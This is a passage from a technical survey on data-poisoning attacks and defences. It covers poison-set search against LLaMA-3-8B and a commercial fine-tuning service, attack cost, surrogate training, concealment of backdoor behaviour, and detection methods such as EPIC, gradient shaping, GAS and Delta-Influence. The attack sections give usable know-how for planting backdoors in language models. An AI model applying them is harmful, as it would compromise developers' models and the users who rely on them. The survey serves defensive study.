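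The text model doesn't have to find the best set, only to rank a good one high enough for testing. Let $R(S)$ be the true strength of set $S$ and $\hat{R}(S)$ its predicted strength. If the attacker tests the group $A$ of sets with the highest predictions, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ or zero, whichever is larger, then

$$R(S_{\text{best}}) - R(S_{\text{chosen}}) \;\le\; \big[R(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat{R}(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ + \min_{S \in A} \big[\hat{R}(S) - R(S)\big]_+$$

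Suppose the best candidate set would succeed 80% of the time, but the text model predicts 60% and the attacker never tests that set. Every set the attacker does test must then have a prediction of at least 60%. If the prediction for one of those is only 5 points too high, that set succeeds at least 55% of the time, so the attacker loses at most 25 points compared with using the best set.

#### Whole sets against single examples

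Muhamed and colleagues compared SAILS with methods that score each example separately, many of which other attacks also use. They also tested TRAK, a relative of influence functions that compresses the gradients and estimates curvature from clean training examples. These methods used the weights of LLaMA-3-8B, the model under attack, so they didn't have to transfer from a surrogate.

The table gives success rates after fine-tuning on sets of five or nine poisons and about 1,000 clean examples. Except in the first and second-to-last rows, each method tested ten sets at this scale and kept the best.

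| How the attacker chose the set | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average result | 20% | 29% | 34% |
| At random, best of ten | 29% | 35% | 37% |
| Dot product of gradients | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| One simulated training step | 4% | 36% | 4% |
| Five simulated training steps | 45% | 41% | 6% |
| Gradient Cancelling | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| TRAK, better of two versions | 48% | 43% | 56% |
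| At random, best of 120 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| SAILS | 80% | 69% | 58% |

SAILS also used about 1,500 smaller fine-tuning runs to train its text model, so the fairest comparison is with the best of 120 random sets, which took about the same computation. SAILS did better on all three tasks, although its lead over TRAK on compliance was only two points. The text model had learned from shorter runs with two to five poisons and fewer clean examples, so its predictions carried over to a longer training process.

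In a separate comparison at the smaller scale, SAILS, random search and the strongest influence-based method each got 1,500 runs. SAILS averaged 77%, while the other two both averaged 56%.

The problem was partly that TRAK scored individual examples inaccurately. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each candidate alone and compared the resulting ranking with TRAK's. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance. They suggest that scores from a single checkpoint don't capture how the model changes over many epochs of fine-tuning.

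Each poison's effect also depended strongly on the others in the set. In the smaller refusal task, Muhamed and colleagues built a set one poison at a time, testing every possible addition at each step and keeping the best. The backdoor never worked with two poisons, but it worked 33% of the time with three and 76% with four. It worked 49% of the time with the four examples that did best alone, and never with four copies of the best single example.

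One remedy is to penalize examples that resemble those already in the set. With the best penalty tested, TRAK reached 76% on the full refusal task, close to SAILS, but only 49% on command. A larger pool of examples didn't solve the problem either. On SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, expanding the pool from 900 requests to 50,000 raised the predicted strength of TRAK's sets but lowered their actual success from 36% to 16%. A wider search can turn up more examples whose scores are too high. The same expansion raised SAILS's success from 60% to 68%.

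TRAK was still useful when the attacker could do very few runs. It got its 36% on SmolLM with only ten runs, while SAILS needs many more before its text model makes useful predictions.

#### Other runs and other models

Muhamed and colleagues processed the whole dataset at every training step in their main experiments, which made the measurements repeatable by removing the random batch order. Real victims usually train on small batches. When the researchers retrained that way, the sets from SAILS still did better on average than those from influence scores, but results varied between seeds.

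They then doubled the clean data without changing the poisons. The backdoor stopped working entirely in whole-dataset training, but with small batches it still worked up to 71% of the time on some seeds. A defender who tested only whole-dataset training, because it is repeatable, would have wrongly concluded that the extra clean data had stopped the attack.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B on nine other models, without optimizing them again. The best of ten SAILS sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for refusal, six for compliance and four for command. This is weak evidence for their view that good sets partly generalize across architectures, because if the two methods were equally good, SAILS would still win on at least six of nine models about a quarter of the time. Taking the best of ten also seems to assume that the attacker can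 test sets on the new model, which isn't possible if the victim's model is unknown.

An attacker who can fine-tune the same model as the victim doesn't need poison sets to transfer between models. SAILS needs only the text of the poisons and the measured results, so it also works through a commercial fine-tuning service that hides the weights. Muhamed and colleagues used such a service to attack Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on the refusal task. After 200 fine-tuning runs, SAILS found a pair of poisons that worked 72% of the time when mixed with 200 clean examples. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best of 200 reached 46%.

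## What the attacks cost in computation and storage

An attacker can often improve a forecast by using more computation for extra surrogates, longer simulations or more recent checkpoints. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the extra computation costs and what the attacker could achieve without it.

### A formula for the cost

Suppose the attacker trains $M$ surrogates for an average of $E$ epochs each before crafting starts. They then update the poisons $U$ times. For every update they simulate $K$ training steps on each surrogate, and each step processes a share $q$ of the dataset. To keep the predictions from going stale, they also train every surrogate for $F$ more epochs on $R$ occasions. Measured in epochs of ordinary training, the attack costs roughly

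$$C \approx \underbrace{M E}_{\text{surrogates}} + \underbrace{2\, U M K q}_{\text{crafting}} + \underbrace{R M F}_{\text{refreshing}}$$

The 2 appears because the attacker first simulates each step and then differentiates back through it.

For MetaPoison, the crafting term is 2 × 60 × 24 × 2 = 5,760. Huang and colleagues describe this as the number of forward and backward passes per poison and compare it with the 12,000 that Shafahi and colleagues reported for their 2018 attack. They conclude that the two attacks need about the same computation, leaving aside the surrogates' initial training. But MetaPoison also has to process the clean data, so $q$ is 1, whereas the older attack passes only the poisons through the network. With 500 poisons in a dataset of 50,000 images, MetaPoison processes 99 clean images for every poison.

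Training 24 surrogates for 1, 2, 3, and up to 24 epochs adds 300 epochs, and training each for one more epoch after every update adds 1,440, which brings the total to 7,500. Geiping and colleagues, who wanted to show how expensive MetaPoison was, arrived at 8,893, mainly because they also double the clean epochs, although the attacker doesn't differentiate through those. Both totals are based on a full pass through the data for every simulated step. They may be too high, since Huang and colleagues used small batches and stopped after one sweep.

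The measured time is a better guide to the cost. Crafting 500 poisons took about 6 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor), or 5 with saved surrogate checkpoints. Loading only the initial surrogates should save about 4% of the work, or a quarter of an hour, so the saving of a full hour suggests that the checkpoints also replaced much of the later clean training. They can do this because the surrogates never keep what they learn from the poisons, which also means that one set of checkpoints can be used for any number of targets.

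The next table applies the formula to three attacks that poison 1% of CIFAR-10. It assumes that the first surrogate in Souri and colleagues' attack trains for 40 epochs, as long as each later retraining.

| Attack | Surrogates | Crafting | Refreshing | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 24 surrogates | 300 | 5,760 | 1,440 | 7,500 |
| Geiping and colleagues, one surrogate | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
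| Souri and colleagues, one surrogate | 40 | 5 | 160 | 205 |

These are estimates from the published settings, and an epoch takes longer on a larger network. Gradient matching takes little computation because each step processes only the poisons, so $q$ is 0.01. In Souri and colleagues' attack, almost all the computation goes into training, and most of that training is retraining the surrogate to keep it up to date. The surrogate's later checkpoints are trained on one set of poisons, so an attacker with a new target would have to repeat the retraining.

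### Comparing the methods

The difference in computation between the first two attacks grows with the size of the dataset. MetaPoison takes thousands of epochs however few images the attacker alters, and an epoch of ImageNet takes far longer than an epoch of CIFAR-10. The computation for gradient matching depends on the number of poisons. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet, crafting took only two epochs by the formula, and they used a public surrogate that they didn't have to train.

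Poisoning ImageNet reportedly took under 4 GPU-hours, as measured. MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days, about 3,000 times as long, according to an estimate calculated from a count of epochs.

In early 2020, Huang and colleagues suggested that researchers would have time to prepare defences because crafting poisoned data took so much computation. Gradient matching eliminated most of that computation within the year.

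#### Metagradients

For metagradients, Engstrom and colleagues give the cost relative to an ordinary training run. If their REPLAY algorithm divides each stretch of a $T$-step run into $k$ segments, it stores about $k \log_k T$ states at once and runs training $1 + \log_k T$ times. For 1,000 steps, this gives the attacker the following choices:

| Segments at each level | States stored at once | Training runs |
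|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 32 | 64 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

Storing more states saves computation, but the saving soon becomes small. Going from 30 states to 1,000 only halves the number of runs.

Counting runs underestimates the computation needed, because differentiating through a training step requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation also needs higher numerical precision than much ordinary training uses, and it can't yet use the specialized software that speeds up standard training.

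A poisoner has to repeat this computation at every update, and the updates have to run one after another. In a separate experiment on learning rates, 50 metagradient updates matched a search over more than 1,000 settings, although someone with enough processors could test all those settings at the same time. Muhamed and colleagues' search for effective sets of poisons is easier to run in parallel. It takes about 76 GPU-hours at their smaller scale, which 16 processors can finish in five and a half hours.

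#### Curvature

Influence functions need only one trained model, but estimating its curvature can require a lot of storage. EK-FAC, the approximation that Rosser and colleagues use, stores two tables for each layer. One grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the other with the square of the number of outputs. Language models with around 7 billion weights often have dozens of layers with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. Each of these layers has 67 million weights, but its two tables have 285 million entries, which take up 1.1 GB at four bytes per entry.

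Ranking the training documents also requires computing a gradient for each one. Developers usually pretrain a language model on most of its text only once, so ranking them all would take about as much computation as pretraining again. Rosser and colleagues avoided this by choosing their edits from a small final part of the training data.

Kowal and colleagues got a more than 20-fold speed-up by leaving out curvature. This is the closest thing to a measured comparison, though they were not crafting poisons.

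### Storing checkpoints or training surrogates

Pythia has 154 public checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of the version with 6.9 billion weights takes 13.8 GB, so all 154 take about 2.1 TB and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

To resume the run exactly, the attacker also needs the optimizer's state. Adam stores two extra numbers per weight, usually at four bytes each, which adds 55.2 GB per checkpoint and brings the total for all 154 checkpoints to about 10.6 TB. An attacker may not need that many. In Chen and colleagues' image experiments, the benefit of using more checkpoints levelled off at about 30, and 30 from Pythia would take 414 GB without the optimizer's state.

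Training a comparable surrogate is much more expensive. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the run took roughly

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 8,600 hours, or almost a year. Muhamed and colleagues estimate cloud prices that work out at $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, which would put one surrogate at roughly $9,000 to $17,000. Two dozen would take over 200,000 GPU-hours.

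Crafting the poisons can take far less computation than training the surrogate model. For each secret, Bouaziz and colleagues optimized 64 poisons of 256 tokens for 200 steps, which means processing about 3.3 million tokens. Their surrogates had trained on at least 20 billion. Even if crafting takes several times as much computation per token as training, the surrogate accounts for nearly all the computation, unless the attacker can download one or reuse one for many attacks.

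#### What a smaller surrogate must preserve

A surrogate model with a tenth of the weights takes about a tenth of the computation to train on the same text. An attacker choosing between two poison texts only needs the surrogate to predict which works better, not the exact size of each effect. If the surrogate predicts that one text will lower the adversarial loss by 0.1 and another by 0.2, and the true figures are 0.5 and 0.9, the attacker still makes the right choice. The prediction is useless if the surrogate reverses the order. Both models should also split a crafted text into the same tokens, or the victim will train on a different sequence from the one the attacker optimized.

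Preserving the order of the poisons may be difficult. Muhamed and colleagues found that gradient-based scores ranked individual poisons poorly on some tasks, even when the scores came from the model under attack.

The attacker also has to decide how many poisons to use, which depends on the size of the effect. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* found that the exponent linking the share of poison to the damage varies with model size and training time, both for gibberish and for text that switches language. Suppose the exponent is 1 in the surrogate and 1.5 in the victim. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a tenth in the surrogate but to about a thirtieth in the victim, so an attacker who relied on the surrogate would use too little poison. The paper's poisons were not optimized, so the exponents for crafted ones could differ.

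### Whether optimization is worth the price

An attacker who uses fixed text needs none of this computation or storage. About 250 ready-made documents were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor at every model size they tested. For a backdoor this simple, an attacker who can place a few hundred documents has little reason to compute a forecast.

Rosser and colleagues compared Infusion with simpler attacks on images, running 50 experiments per method. Infusion's subtle edits to 100 training images worked much better than replacing one training image with a mislabelled copy of the target photo. Replacing 100 images with such copies, which requires no crafting, usually worked better than Infusion, although Infusion came close in some experiments.

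Concealment also weakened Wallace and colleagues' attack on film reviews. Its success rate fell by about half when they optimized the poisons to hide the trigger phrase.

#### Using fewer poisons

Optimization can also reduce the number of poisons. If each poison costs the attacker an amount $c$ to place, counting the risk of discovery, and optimization cuts the number from $n_{\text{fixed}}$ to $n_{\text{opt}}$, it pays for itself when

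$$\text{cost of optimization} < c\,(n_{\text{fixed}} - n_{\text{opt}})$$

Suppose the attacker spends $100 to cut the number of poisons from 20 to 5. This saves money if placing each poison costs more than about $7. It would be worth it for someone who has to bribe a data labeller for every example, but not for someone who can post unlimited comments on public web pages.

The $100 figure is realistic for some attacks. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that their 76 GPU-hours cost $75 to $150. Nearly all of that time goes to 1,500 fine-tuning runs of about three minutes each. Training the text model that predicts which sets will work takes 20 minutes, and scoring 500,000 candidate sets takes another five. They raised the average success rate by 21 percentage points over random search with the same number of runs.

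These poisons openly show the unwanted behaviour, so the attacker also keeps the strength of explicit examples. Developing the method took far more computation. The reported experiments used 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours, and preliminary work roughly doubled that, but an attacker who copies a published method doesn't have to repeat its development.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies how to poison the preference labels that train a reward model while changing fewer of them. On synthetic data, optimization greatly reduced the number of flipped labels when there were many more examples than features. This is probably because many sets of labels then produce nearly the same model, so the attacker can look for one that requires fewer flips. These results may not carry over to a real reward model. The "cost" in the title refers to how many labels are changed,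 not to computation.

#### Hiding the behaviour

The case for optimization is strongest when the training data must not show the behaviour at all. Bouaziz and colleagues taught language models secrets under this constraint, and their optimized poisons worked much better than a handmade alternative.

So far, the tampering in such poisons has been easier to notice than the attacker's goal. One children's story began "Once upon a stern there one" after Infusion edited it. Rosser and colleagues suggest that their edits may evade toxicity classifiers and perplexity filters, which look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The story could plausibly evade a toxicity classifier, because nothing in it is toxic, but a perplexity filter would be more likely to catch it.

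As future work, Rosser and colleagues also suggest optimizing poisons to survive later fine-tuning by extending the forecast through every stage of training. An attacker can't adapt fixed text to the victim's plans in this way. To extend the forecast, though, the attacker would need a surrogate for each stage and a good guess at the data the victim will use there.

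## How defenders use the training record

Most attackers have to approximate the victim's checkpoints, but the developer training the model has the real ones. The developer can save the weights at any step, knows the order of the data, and can compute any training example's gradient at any point in the run. However, defenders usually don't know the attacker's goal. In a clean-label attack that targets a single photo, nothing visible in the training data shows which photo the model will get wrong.

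To find a targeted attack, defenders have to look at individual examples, because the usual training curves don't reveal it. In Huang and colleagues' 72 runs at each poison level, the training and validation curves looked the same with and without poison, even when nearly every victim model misclassified the target bird. One extra mistake among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images changes accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

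### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, first asked how many poisons an attack needs. They took 500 images altered by gradient matching and looked for the smallest group that made the attack succeed alone and whose removal made it fail. When the victim trained from scratch, this group contained 8% of the poisons, or about 40 images. In transfer learning, where the victim trains a new last layer on a fixed pretrained network, about 90% of the poisons made by another attack, Bullseye Polytope, were effective.

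They attribute the difference to the number of weights involved. The last layer's gradient is a short vector, which many images can match after small changes. The whole network's gradient has millions of entries, so only a few images can come close to matching it within the limit on visible changes.

The effective poisons become easier to spot as training proceeds. Their gradients move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. Because they start from different photos, their gradients don't resemble one another either. Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, removes examples that are isolated in this way:

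1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, pick a set of examples, called medoids, whose gradients best represent the class.
3. Assign every other example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train for a few more epochs, then repeat from the second step.

To save computation, EPIC compares only the gradients at the input to the last layer.

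Suppose a class has four examples with gradients (1, 0), (1.1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (−2, 3), and EPIC picks two medoids. One medoid is among the first three examples and represents all three. The other is the fourth example, which EPIC drops because it represents only itself.

The table shows how well EPIC worked against gradient matching when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poison and victims trained for 200 epochs.

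| Share of images picked as medoids | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

Accuracy falls because EPIC also drops clean images with unusual gradients, and using more medoids leaves more of these images isolated. In transfer learning, EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 86% to 1%, while accuracy stayed at about 95%. Sleeper Agent, the backdoor version of gradient matching, was harder to stop and still succeeded 12% of the time.

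EPIC doesn't require clean reference data, a trusted model or any knowledge of the attack, and it added 10 to 32 minutes to a 78-minute training run. Its main weakness is that it can miss poisons with similar gradients. If the class in the example had a second poison with gradient (−2, 3.1), one of the two would represent the other and EPIC would keep both. Yang and colleagues argue that crafting poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. Their main experiments did not test such an attack.

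### Limiting each example's gradient

A defender can also keep every example and restrict how much each one can change the model. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples. In one test, they laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses and labelled the results "dress". The gradients of these poisons were longer than those of clean images and pointed in different directions. The difference in length was larger when the model had already trained on clean data, because it then fitted the clean images well, which made their gradients short.

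Their proposal, *gradient shaping*, is to limit both differences. They tested it with DP-SGD, a training method that researchers developed to protect the privacy of individual training examples. For a batch of $b$ examples with gradients $g_i$, DP-SGD uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{random noise}\right)$$

Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, and the noise helps hide the remaining influence. Suppose a batch has 99 clean gradients of length 1 and one poisoned gradient of length 20. The poisoned gradient accounts for 17% of the total length before clipping and 1% after clipping with $C = 1$.

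DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poison. It also forced the attacker to use more poisons in targeted attacks that relied on several. It did little against one strong indiscriminate attack, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

DP-SGD can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When Yang and colleagues tested it against gradient matching, the attack's success rate fell from 45% to 2%, but the model's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.7%. EPIC with 10% medoids gave about the same protection and kept accuracy at 92.5%. DP-SGD removes no data, so it can't discard clean examples by mistake, but its clipping and noise still affect them. Attackers can also adapt to DP-SGD. Yang and colleagues cite 2020 work by Veldanda and Garg, who did this by changing the gradient signals they used to craft the poisoned examples.

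### Tracing an attack through saved checkpoints

Clipping affects only long gradients, and poisons don't always have them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to 10,000 clean images. The networks learned the zeros quickly, and the loss on them was soon far lower than on most clean images. Low loss means a short gradient, so standard influence estimates rated the zeros as unimportant, even though they caused the networks to classify every new zero as an aeroplane.

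Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected this by dividing each gradient by its length. TracIn adds up the dot products of gradients at several checkpoints, so after the correction it adds up cosines:

$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \cos\big(g_z(\theta_t),\, g_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient for the input under investigation, with the finished model's answer as the label. Each method's score measures how well it ranked the zeros above the clean images, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets about 0.015. Influence functions scored 0.03, TracIn with checkpoints 0.31 and GAS 0.98.

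The same correction raised the score of influence functions, which use only the final weights, to just 0.22, although another method based on the final weights reached 0.78. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that saved checkpoints make evasion harder. An attacker can craft poisons that look harmless at the end of training, but their gradients have to align with the target's at some point in training for the attack to work.

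#### Finding the target

GAS can also help a defender who doesn't know which input the attacker is targeting. A small number of poisons can change a prediction only if each influences it unusually strongly, while most ordinary predictions depend weakly on many examples. The defender therefore computes GAS scores for each input worth checking and looks for inputs with an abnormal number of very high scores. In tests on Convex Polytope, which attacks a single image, the true target ranked first about three times out of four.

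Once the defender has a likely target, they remove the examples with the most abnormal scores, retrain, and repeat until the model stops giving the attacker's answer. The attack on that input therefore always fails eventually, and it is more useful to ask what else the procedure removes.

| Attack | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% |
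| Wallace and colleagues' film reviews | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Convex Polytope | 65.1% | 0.02% |

Accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. Investigating one input affected by a backdoor also protected most of the others. The speech backdoor's overall success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

The defender needs the training data, a series of checkpoints and the learning rate at each one. The defender must also compute a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, which would take an enormous amount of computation for a large language model.

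#### Attackers who know about the defence

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested two such attackers. The first built the image backdoor from images that seemed to have little influence on the target. Even when this attacker knew the victim's random starting weights, the detection score fell by only 7%, to 0.93.

The second attacker crafted Convex Polytope poisons to have low GAS scores on surrogate checkpoints as well as a low adversarial loss. The detection score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank went from 1.16 to 1.28. Memory limits forced this attacker to use fewer poisons and surrogate checkpoints than usual, so an attacker with better hardware might do more damage.

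The method can also miss attacks that use very few poisons, or so many (such as 10% of the data) that the poisons no longer look unusual.

### Influence that collapses when the input changes

A defender who kept no intermediate checkpoints can still investigate a mistake. *Delta-Influence*, published in final form in 2026, requires the finished model, the training data and one input that the attack affected. It estimates influence with EK-FAC, the same approximation that Infusion uses.

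The defender alters the affected input, for example by blurring or rotating it, and pairs it with a random label. If $S(z, x)$ is how strongly training example $z$ supports the answer attached to input $x$, and $x'$ is the altered version, the change is

$$\Delta S(z) = S(z, x') - S(z, x)$$

Poisoned examples support a particular wrong answer, so their scores should fall sharply whenever the defender alters the input. A clean example's score may fall after some alterations but usually not after all of them. The defender tries many alterations, flags the examples whose scores drop sharply almost every time, and retrains without them.

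*Delta-Influence* reports that attack success fell below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, while the next best methods achieved this in three. However, most of the flagged images were clean. The table gives approximate numbers, calculated from the reported detection rates for training sets of 50,000 images.

| Dataset and attack | Poisons present | Poisons removed | Clean images removed |
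|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 500 | 500 | 3,300 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 500 | 97 | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-10, corner patch | 500 | 496 | 2,300 |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 125 | 125 | 4,200 |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 125 | 78 | 3,600 |
| CIFAR-100, corner patch | 350 | 339 | 570 |

These false removals amount to between 1% and 8% of the training data, far more than in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, though the two sets of experiments used different attacks and networks. They lowered accuracy only slightly. After the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, the retrained model reached 91.0% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for one trained without the false removals. Investigating more affected inputs also helps. In a test on larger photos with the corner patch, using five inputs instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisons from 49% to 67%.

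In the second row, removing a fifth of the poisons stopped the attack. When the researchers removed the other four-fifths, the attack still succeeded every time. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that only a few gradient-matching poisons are effective. The test is small, though, because each of these attacks has only one target and the researchers averaged over three random seeds.

The method was less reliable when it started from a known poison instead of an affected input. On CIFAR-10, starting from a known poison left the gradient-matching attack fully effective. None of the three attacks was designed to evade the method, so these results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

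### Predicting which inputs are easy to attack

Huang and colleagues found that their attack's success depended heavily on the target photo. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, looked for a way to predict this from clean training runs, without crafting any poisons. Their main measure is the share of epochs in which the model classifies an input correctly, averaged over many runs. With $M$ runs of $N$ epochs, it is

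$$\text{EPA}(x) = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x) = y\}$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the model from run $m$ at epoch $n$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if its answer matches the correct label $y$ and 0 otherwise. An input that the model learns late or keeps forgetting has a low EPA and should be easier to attack.

Researchers picked the 50 CIFAR-10 test images with the highest EPA in each class and the 50 with the lowest, then ran 72,000 gradient-matching attacks on them. Low-EPA images were generally much easier to attack. For example, the attack succeeded 22% of the time on a car with an EPA of nearly 1 and 99% of the time on a car with an EPA of 0.03. The result for the second car is weak evidence, because clean models nearly always misclassified it.

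The results for transfer learning are more convincing, because Xu and colleagues used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Feature Collision succeeded on 28% of the low-EPA images and 1% of the high-EPA ones. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 95% and 50%, respectively.

EPA doesn't show which wrong answer an attacker could most easily produce. To estimate this, Xu and colleagues take one gradient step from the clean weights towards each wrong label and measure how large the step must be to change the prediction. For each of the ten classes, they compared the wrong labels that were hardest and easiest to produce with a real attack. The easier label needed the smaller step in eight classes. Lu and colleagues' minimum ratio of poisons, calculated for the weights after that step, also put the two labels in the right order in eight classes.

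This method shows the developer which inputs to watch, such as a particular face in a recognition system, but it doesn't remove any data. Computing EPA took 100 training runs on CIFAR-10, and the developer has to know the correct labels. The data for those runs should also be clean, which a developer worried about poisoning can't be sure of. Xu and colleagues tested existing attacks, not attackers who responded to the predictions. An attacker who could choose among several targets might use the same scores to pick the easiest one.

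### What publishing checkpoints gives each side

If a developer publishes the training data and checkpoints, outsiders can run these investigations too. *Delta-Influence* requires only the finished model and the data, while GAS also needs intermediate checkpoints and learning rates. Researchers can use the published order of the data to connect a change in the model to the text it had just been trained on. Pythia's public checkpoints made Souly and colleagues' experiments on the timing of poisons possible.

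Attackers can download the same files, which saves them from having to train a comparable surrogate.

The clearest evidence that access helps attackers concerns finished models. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded far more often when the attacker had the pretrained network that the victim built on. Developers give attackers this advantage whenever they release a model for others to fine-tune, even if they don't publish earlier checkpoints.

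There is much less evidence about intermediate checkpoints. Searches in 2026 found no attack that optimized its poisons on the intermediate checkpoints of an open training run. The secrets that Bouaziz and colleagues crafted worked on models with different random starting weights, so an attacker who knows the architecture may gain little from having the victim's exact weights. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment, an attacker who knew the starting weights barely reduced detection, but that was one test of a simple way to choose images.

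Knowing the order of past data helps an attacker mainly if someone repeats the run. Shumailov and colleagues did serious damage by changing only the order of the data, but their attacker controlled the order rather than just knowing it. A developer who plans to continue training from a published checkpoint can shuffle the new data with a secret random seed and publish the order after the run. Researchers would still get the full record, but an attacker would get the order too late to use it against that run.
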